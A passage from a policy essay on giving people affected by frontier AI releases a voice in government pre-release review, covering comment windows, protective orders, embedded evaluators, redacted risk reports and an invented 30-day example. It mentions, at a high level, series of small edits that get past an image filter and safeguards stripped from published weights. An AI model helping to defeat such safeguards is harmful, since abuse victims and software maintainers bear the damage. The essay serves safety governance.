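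- **The developer hosts the model** and fixes the flaw after three weeks, a little longer than Fable 5 was unavailable. The harm comes to $150 million, so the wait is worthwhile only if the chance that the review finds and prevents such a flaw is above 67% (100 ÷ 150).
- **The weights are public** and the harm continues for two years. It comes to $5.2 billion, so a chance of just 2% is enough (100 ÷ 5,200).

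A review could therefore be well worth the delay for a downloadable model even if it would not be for most hosted ones. The calculation assumes that a dollar of harm to a victim matters as much as a dollar of benefit to a customer. Anyone who thinks developers owe a special justification to the people they put at risk would accept a longer wait than these percentages imply.

### Ways to shorten the wait

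#### One review for a whole class

An agency can study a type of project once and then write a shorter supplement for each project of that type. Environmental lawyers call the initial study a programmatic review and the supplements tiered reviews. Among the energy projects that Zapatka and Landau examined, the median time was 593 days for a tiered statement, 914 for a programmatic one and 1,087 for an ordinary one.

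On those medians, each supplement saves 494 days, so the time saved makes up for the programmatic review by the second project. The first project is delayed if it has to wait for both documents, which would take 1,507 days. The samples are small and the ranges overlap a lot, so the true saving could be quite different. Supplements can also be slow. The median tiered assessment took 734 days, compared with 421 for an ordinary assessment, although a tiered assessment can still save time if it replaces a full statement.

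An AI agency might study all models that edit photographs of real people as a group, then review only what had changed in each new one. Organisations that support abuse victims could then focus on one proceeding instead of a dozen. But they would have to comment before they knew what the next model could do, and its developer would have a reason to report that nothing important had changed. Frontier models also gain new abilities quickly, so the original study might be out of date after two or three releases.

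#### A deadline with approval by default

A fixed window gives developers a date to plan around. In the United States, a company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA objects. Federal agencies can similarly issue a "direct final rule", which takes effect on a set date unless someone files an adverse comment, in which case the agency withdraws it.

*Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found 12 major rules of this kind between January 2013 and January 2025. The agencies reported no adverse comments on any of them. Eleven were energy or water standards under a special law. The method is meant for subjects that nobody is likely to disagree about. Someone would object to almost every frontier model, so the process couldn't let a single objection stop a release.

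Under approval by default, a model is approved if the agency fails to act. An agency that is short of staff, or has 5,000 technical comments to check, would approve a model without finishing its review. A developer could also wait until day 25 to hand over its test results. Starting the deadline period only when the file is complete, as the environmental deadlines do for some projects, would prevent that, but the agency could then delay a model by asking for one more document. If the agency can extend the deadline whenever it likes, developers lose the certainty the deadline was meant to give them.

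#### Comments during testing

Comments add no time if people send them while the developer is still testing the model. If a 30-day comment period runs alongside 30 days of government access, the two take 30 days in total instead of 60. Early comments can also change what the developer tests. For example, a translators' association could ask the developer to measure likely job losses while there is still time to do so.

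People who comment during testing have to do so without the results, and they may be describing an early version whose behaviour changes before release. The new nuclear hearings have a similar drawback. A short second comment period after the results come out would help, but it would add perhaps a week or two. Developers would also object that competitors would learn what is coming if a model were announced during testing.

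#### Petitions after release

The quickest option is to release the model first and hear objections afterwards. Agencies already handle urgent rules this way. GAO examined 116 major interim final rules issued without a prior proposal, many of them during the COVID-19 pandemic. Agencies invited comments on 99% of them and received some on 94%. In 2012, GAO had found that agencies asked for comments on only 63% of the major rules they issued without a proposal, but that they often amended or finalised such rules after receiving comments.

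A petition filed after release lets non-users describe real harm instead of predicting it, but it comes too late to prevent the first harms or to recall weights that are already public. If the agency had six months to answer a petition about a hosted model, the developer might replace the model before the answer came. With no deadline, the agency could leave the petition unanswered while the model stayed on sale.

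## What would a workable procedure look like?

If Congress gave an agency in the Commerce Department power over the terms on which developers release frontier models, affected non-users could take part in a government decision. They can't do that while the White House denies making one. No country has tried the combination described below, but each part has a precedent.

| Question | Choice |
|---|---|
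| Which decision is open? | The terms of release, for 30 days while the government tests the model |
| Who may speak? | Anyone in writing, plus a few recognised organisations as intervenors |
| What do they see? | A short public summary, a confidential file and the results of tests they request |
| Who must answer? | The developer, then the agency, in writing and before release |
| What if nobody answers? | A hosted model stays in limited preview for two more weeks, and weights stay unpublished |

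### Opening the terms of release

Most of what non-users know concerns the terms on which a model should be released. A refuge worker can explain why a filter misses a stalker's requests, but she has no special insight into whether the world needs another model. Officials and developers already negotiate such terms. According to SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a critical commentary, a government agency reviewed and approved the thresholds of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters before the model returned in July 2026. That took 19 days, so a safeguard can change within a 30-day window. The agency would still need the power to refuse a release that no terms could make acceptable.

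The window would open on the day the government gets access to the model, so it would not lengthen a 30-day government review, but it would extend a 12-day hold like the one on GPT-5.6 by 18 days. A new feature should also open a window if it lets users do something new to other people, such as edit photographs of them. Otherwise, a repeat of Grok's image feature would go unreviewed because the model behind it was not new. Publishing a model's weights should always open a window.

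Taking public comments just before release would not prevent harm during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier. A public comment period before each training run would be impractical, because developers do so many runs and keep most of them secret. The agency could instead set general rules for internal testing, such as keeping agents off the live internet, and take comments on those rules once.

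### Choosing the speakers beforehand

Anyone could comment on the public summary. A smaller group of organisations would take part as intervenors, with access to confidential evidence and a right to an individual answer. The agency would recognise intervenors for two years at a time, so that disputes over who qualifies don't take up much of each 30-day window.

A workable procedure would seek out representatives of groups facing serious and concentrated harm: victims of image abuse, people targeted by fraud, maintainers of widely used software, and workers in occupations whose tasks the developer tests its models on. Nobody would have to prove that they will be harmed. Patients and others who would gain from a release should also have seats, as should foreign organisations. The seats would need public funding, partly paid in advance.

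This arrangement favours harms that somebody has already noticed. Services Australia would never have registered as a likely victim of OpenAI's agents. One seat should therefore go to a public advocate, whose staff would look for affected people no registered organisation represents.

### Giving them evidence they can use

In *Voices In, Voices Out*, Kaminski examines several laws and guidelines that bring affected people into the governance of AI, and concludes that none adequately provides for the transparency and expertise those people would need to have any power. These are separate needs, since an organisation may receive a document it lacks the expertise to interpret, or hire an expert but have no access to the information that expert needs.

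Ajmani and colleagues define an informed stakeholder as someone with enough information and understanding to decide about their own participation. By that standard, publishing more pages can leave stakeholders less informed. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was grateful for it and found almost all of it meaningfully new. But he reads such documents regularly, unlike a survivors' charity with three employees.

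Secrecy makes a workable procedure harder to design because some of the evidence is commercially valuable, some is classified, and some would help an attacker. Each kind needs different precautions. A single rule for all three will either expose dangerous information or withhold evidence that could safely be shared.

#### Redacted reports

A redacted report takes little work to publish and anyone can read it, but readers can't tell how much the missing evidence would have changed their conclusions. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, whose central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded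 two. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

So the public sentence was defensible, but it didn't show how close the judgment was. That matters because Anthropic used a threshold as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

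METR had more trouble publishing its reasons than its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster.

Non-users would probably lose less to redaction than METR's readers did. The pace of a company's research, and the reasons for it, are about the most valuable things a competitor could learn, much more valuable than how often a filter lets through a sexualised photograph. Abuse survivors need to know whether the developer tested single requests or whole conversations, but they don't need to know the model's architecture.

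#### Protective orders

In American lawsuits over trade secrets, a judge can issue a protective order that lets the other side's lawyers and experts read confidential documents if they promise not to pass them on. Breaking the order can bring serious penalties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used similar orders to give intervenors sensitive but unclassified documents.

An AI agency could do the same with commercial secrets and a working method for getting past a safeguard. The survivors' expert could then check that the developer's fix covers the method, without instructions for abusers being published. However, she couldn't tell the survivors exactly what she had read. Developers would worry that the expert might later work for a competitor, so the order should bar such work for a time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "cool off periods" among its protocols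 for outside assessors.

#### Advocates with security clearance

Britain has used special advocates to deal with classified evidence since the late 1990s, at first in immigration cases involving national security. A special advocate is a lawyer with clearance who reads the secret evidence and argues for the person excluded from it. After reading it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords held that people under control orders must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively, even if the details stay secret. In the United States, a 2015 law lets the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance appoint cleared outsiders to argue before it.

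A security-cleared advocate for hospitals could read the government's hacking tests and notice that none involved hospital equipment. But she couldn't ask a hospital engineer whether a particular attack was realistic. A rule like the one in *AF* would require officials to tell hospitals the gist, for instance that the model can break into a common type of medical records system within a few hours. The hospitals could then explain how long they would need to install a fix.

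#### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows more to evaluators, who share their evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives its terms for METR. METR had less access in March, when it reviewed an unredacted risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version (METR, 2026).

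OpenAI chose four organisations. Two of them have described their terms in detail, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with company laptops and office space | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six people for four months |
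| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff | A handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on further requests | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company can keep out of print | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, and what employees said unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
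| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Whether it thinks the redactions are justified | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |

OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and it will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the access doesn't match Sam Altman's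 September pledge.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be especially damaging in a release review, because a model awaiting release is still internal. A statute would have to override the ban.

These evaluators also have their own priorities. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, and nobody appointed the evaluators to represent abuse victims or translators. But they can help those groups because they have access to the model. A survivors' organisation could write a test, and an evaluator could run it and publish the failure rate without giving anyone outside a copy of the model.

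#### What the agency should require

The four methods work best together. On the first day, the developer would publish a plain-language summary of at most ten pages covering what the model can newly do, what the tests found, and which safeguards the developer considered and rejected. An embedded evaluator would confirm that the summary fairly reflects the private evidence, including its uncertainty. That check might have changed "not yet by a factor of 2" to "about two".

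Intervenors' experts would read the confidential file under a protective order, and an advocate with security clearance would see anything classified. Each intervenor could also request two tests. The agency would employ staff to explain the results to organisations without technical experts, which would address the second half of Kaminski's criticism.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a good case for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible, not just an evaluator's verdict. Readers can then judge the evaluator's work, and a company gains less by hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra writes about the danger of losing control of AI, and notes that this could harm outside scientists, who gain much less from fast development than AI company employees do. Non-users are in the same position. Cotra accepts that publication will never be complete.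 For example, METR published its methods for an investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but not its prompts or code.

California already has part of this system. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes how SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence and assigns government bodies to check it. Allowing intervenors would add people who know which questions to ask, such as whether the requests in a test are phrased the way an abuser would phrase them.

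### How emergency medicine consults people who can't consent

American medical researchers have long faced a similar problem. A paramedic treating someone in a prolonged seizure can't ask the patient to join a drug trial, and often can't reach a relative in time. Since 1996 a Food and Drug Administration rule, 21 CFR 50.24, has let researchers enrol such patients without consent under strict conditions. The patient's life must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, the trial must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit, and the trial must be impracticable without enrolling people who haven't consented.

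Before the trial starts, researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which patients will come. They must also publicly disclose the plan, its risks and its expected benefits. They publish the results afterwards. An ethics committee, the institutional review board, decides whether to approve the trial. The community has no veto, and the FDA's guidance distinguishes consultation from consent.

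Open meetings about trials that enrol patients without consent often draw very few people. Researchers have had to visit existing groups, telephone residents at random or advertise on social media. *Consulting Communities When Patients Cannot Consent* (Dickert and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 2,612 people whom researchers had consulted about a trial of seizure drugs. People who took part in a discussion tended to accept enrolment without consent more readily than people who only completed a survey. Discussion may help people understand a trial, or people may find it harder to object to a doctor in person.

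The people consulted also differ from the people enrolled. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed surveys from these consultations and found that about 17% of those surveyed were Black, compared with about 29% of the patients in the trials. Consultation costs from a few thousand to tens of thousands of dollars per site, much of it for staff time, and can take months. A frontier developer could easily afford the expense, but a delay of months would be significant.

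There is little evidence that consultation changes trials, since published accounts rarely describe a redesign that followed from what people said. Consultation also doesn't secure everyone's agreement. In *Enrollment in Research Under Exception from Informed Consent* (2013), Dickert and colleagues interviewed patients from the seizure trial or their relatives. Of the 59 who answered a question about their own or their relative's enrollment without consent, 43 found it acceptable, 10 found it unacceptable and six were neutral.

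The comparison with AI is limited because a patient in a seizure trial might get a better drug, whereas a woman in a doctored photograph gets nothing from the model that made it. The medical rule does not allow trials that offer participants only risk, so it gives no reason to think that consultation alone can justify releasing a model.

Three of its practices are still worth copying:

- Researchers go to groups that already meet instead of waiting for the public to come to a hall.
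- People can often opt out, in some trials by wearing a bracelet. A developer could let people register their faces so that its image editor refuses to alter them, though they would have to trust the developer with a face scan.
- If a review board refuses a trial, the sponsor must tell the FDA and other boards reviewing a substantially equivalent one. An AI agency could likewise give its reasons for restricting one model to everyone reviewing a similar model.

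### Getting an answer before release

Each intervenor could make up to three requests for specific changes, in no more than five pages each. These limits protect officials from thousands of plausible technical objections. The developer would have four days to accept each request or explain its refusal, including how much time and money the change would take. The developer answers first because only its engineers know whether a new filter would take three days or three months.

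The agency then decides and gives reasons. The developer shouldn't make this decision, because it loses revenue whenever it accepts a costly request. For comments from the general public, the agency would group similar points and answer the significant ones.

Tech Policy Press describes how participants can feel they wasted their time when nobody uses their contribution, and how hard it is to choose between groups that want different things. A written answer helps with the first problem, because a group can see that the agency understood its evidence and why it preferred something else. It doesn't remove the second problem, since survivors may want a filter that blocks any edit to a stranger's body, while a hospital needs to edit clinical photographs. The agency would have to choose between them or write an exception, and one side may still think it chose badly.

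### What happens if nobody answers

Whoever fails to reply should bear the penalty. If the developer misses its four-day deadline, the 30-day period pauses until it replies, which it can do at any time.

If the agency misses its own deadline, non-users still have no answer, though the developer is not at fault. A hosted model could then stay in limited preview for another 14 days before going on general release with every safeguard the developer had accepted. This default approval would apply only to hosted models, because the developer can still change or withdraw them. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights would have to wait for the agency's decision.

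During the extra two weeks, an intervenor with standing could ask a judge to order an answer within seven days, but the judge would not decide whether to release the model. After release, anyone could petition the agency about actual harm, and the agency would have 30 days to respond.

### Should affected people have a veto?

Under this design, an agency could read a survivors' group's evidence, answer it properly and still allow the release. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) would give affected groups more power. It proposes public comment for low-risk uses of AI, citizen panels for medium-risk ones and "binding co-governance" for high-risk ones. Under co-governance, stakeholder groups would share formal authority over the decision, including a right of veto. Safety committees could require design changes or shut a system down.

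The Greenlining Institute (2025), a Californian racial-justice organisation, wants outside assessments of frontier models to include the communities most affected. These communities would help design models and evaluate whether a system should go ahead. In the institute's example, developers would work with care workers, older people and care recipients to design a model that supports the workers. Those groups are much easier to bring together than everyone a general-purpose model might affect.

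A veto would change how developers behave before the review begins, because a company that needs the survivors' agreement has a strong reason to fix its image filter early. If the company only has to answer them, it may write a polite refusal, so Arnstein's charge of tokenism applies to this procedure too.

The main difficulty is deciding who would hold the veto. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that they have no clear method for identifying community representatives and establishing their legitimacy. This weakness is manageable if the group only gives evidence, because the agency can check it. It is much more serious if the group can stop a release for everybody, including victims who disagree with the group and patients who would benefit from the release.

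Each additional veto would also make it more likely that a release is blocked. If eight groups each independently had a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refused would be about 57% (1 − 0.9⁸). A group could demand money for unrelated purposes in return for its consent, or a competitor could pay it to refuse.

Vetoes work better where it is clear whose consent counts. Under a 1976 Australian law, Aboriginal traditional owners in the Northern Territory can refuse mineral exploration on their land. A German employer with a works council, which employees elect, needs the council's agreement to introduce software that monitors staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. People with photographs online have no comparable boundary or electorate.

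Binding standards would achieve some of what a veto is meant to achieve. After taking comments, the agency could bar the sale of any image editor if more than a set share of attempts to undress a real person succeed. A model that failed would stay off the market, however well its developer explained the failure. Survivors would have influenced a limit that applies to every developer, and would not have to argue for it again at each release.

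### A 30-day window, day by day

The companies, models and figures in this example are invented. A developer called Halden wants to release Larch, a hosted model that finds software flaws, edits photographs and translates documents. Halden also plans to publish the weights of a smaller version, Larch Mini. Three of the intervenors are an abuse-survivors' group, a translators' union and a body representing open-source software maintainers.

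On day 1, the government gets access to both models and Halden publishes its summary. Larch refuses 99% of direct requests to undress a real person. It has found 60 serious flaws in widely used open-source programs. In a blind test, clients couldn't tell its legal translations from a professional's.

On day 3, the groups' experts sign a protective order and open the file. The survivors' expert sees that Halden tested only single requests. The maintainers' expert discovers that Halden has reported only 15 of the 60 flaws to the people who could fix them. The union finds nothing about how much paid work would remain for translators.

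On **day 5**, each group requests tests. The survivors supply 400 series of small edits based on real cases. The maintainers want to know which flaws Larch Mini can find once somebody removes its safeguards. The union asks how long a professional takes to correct Larch's translations.

From day 6 to day 13, an embedded evaluator runs the tests. Of the 400 series, 124 (31%) end in a sexualised image. Larch Mini finds 45 of the 60 flaws. Correcting a translation takes 40% as long as producing one from scratch.

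**Day 14.** The evaluator publishes those figures but keeps the successful series of edits and the details of the flaws confidential.

**On day 17**, the groups file their requests. The survivors want a filter that examines the whole series. They also want Larch Mini to have no image editing, because users could remove its filter. The maintainers want immediate notice of all 60 flaws and time to fix them. The union asks for a six-month delay, publication of test results by occupation, and payments for lost work.

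**On day 21,** Halden accepts both of the survivors' requests and agrees to report the flaws. It opposes delaying Larch Mini because a competitor's downloadable model can already find 20 of the flaws. It rejects the delay and payments the union requested.

**Day 23.** Officials question Halden and the groups at a half-day meeting.

From day 24 to day 28, Halden trains the new filter and the evaluator repeats the test. Now 8 of the 400 series (2%) succeed. With a sample of that size, the true rate for similar series could plausibly be from 1% to 4%. The filter also blocks 3% of ordinary portrait edits. If Halden had needed more time, it could have released Larch with photo editing switched off.

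On day 30, the agency publishes its decision. Larch can go on general release the next day with the new filter, but only vetted security teams may use its flaw-finding tools for the first three weeks. Halden must wait 45 days to release Larch Mini's weights and must remove image editing from them.

| | Survivors' group | Software maintainers | Translators' union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | A filter for series of edits; no image editing in Larch Mini | Limits on who can use the flaw-finding tools | None that would protect jobs |
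| Staging | Photo editing could have come later | Three weeks for Larch, 45 days for Larch Mini | No delay |
| Notice | A contact for urgent removal requests | Details of all 60 flaws | Test results by occupation |
| Compensation | A fund for removing images and supporting victims, if the statute allows it | Payment for urgent repairs, on the same condition | None |
| What it could not change | Other developers' tools, or copies of images that people have saved | Whether owners of affected systems install the repairs | Whether clients replace translators |

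The survivors did well because they supplied a test Halden had missed, and Halden could fix the problem without abandoning the product. At a 2% failure rate, 10,000 similar attempts would still produce about 200 sexualised images. The maintainers mainly gained time. Both results depend on expertise and on an evaluator with enough staff to run every test in eight days, which may be optimistic.

### Why bargaining may serve workers better

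The union's evidence was as good as the other groups', but Halden could not offer it anything like a filter, because the harm comes from a model that translates well. A delay would help translators only if their clients had nothing else to use, and restricting Larch to poor translations would hurt the people who need good ones. Translators would also lose work through later decisions by thousands of clients.

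Unions can bargain with the people who make those decisions. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 lasted 148 days and ended with a contract under which studios can't require a writer to use AI and must disclose any AI-generated material they give a writer. The contract does not cover the release of new models. A union can also renegotiate these terms when its contract expires, and by then it will know more about how the models affect its members' work.

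Many translators are freelancers, however, and American antitrust law generally prevents independent contractors from bargaining collectively over their rates, so they would need legislation before they could do so. The European Commission issued guidelines in 2022 that let many self-employed people without employees negotiate together.

Legislation can also help people without requiring them to show that a particular model harmed them. The American WARN Act of 1988 generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers who lost jobs because of foreign competition could get retraining and income support. They had to show that trade had contributed to the losses at their employer, but not which trade agreement was responsible. The programme stopped accepting new petitions in 2022. Congress could create a similar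 programme for AI, funded by a levy on developers, though freelancers who lose clients gradually would still struggle to show when they became unemployed.

The 30 days could still help the union prepare. The union now has an independent measurement showing that correcting Larch's translations takes 40% of the usual time. If clients offer 20% of the usual fee, translators can use that figure to argue for 40%.
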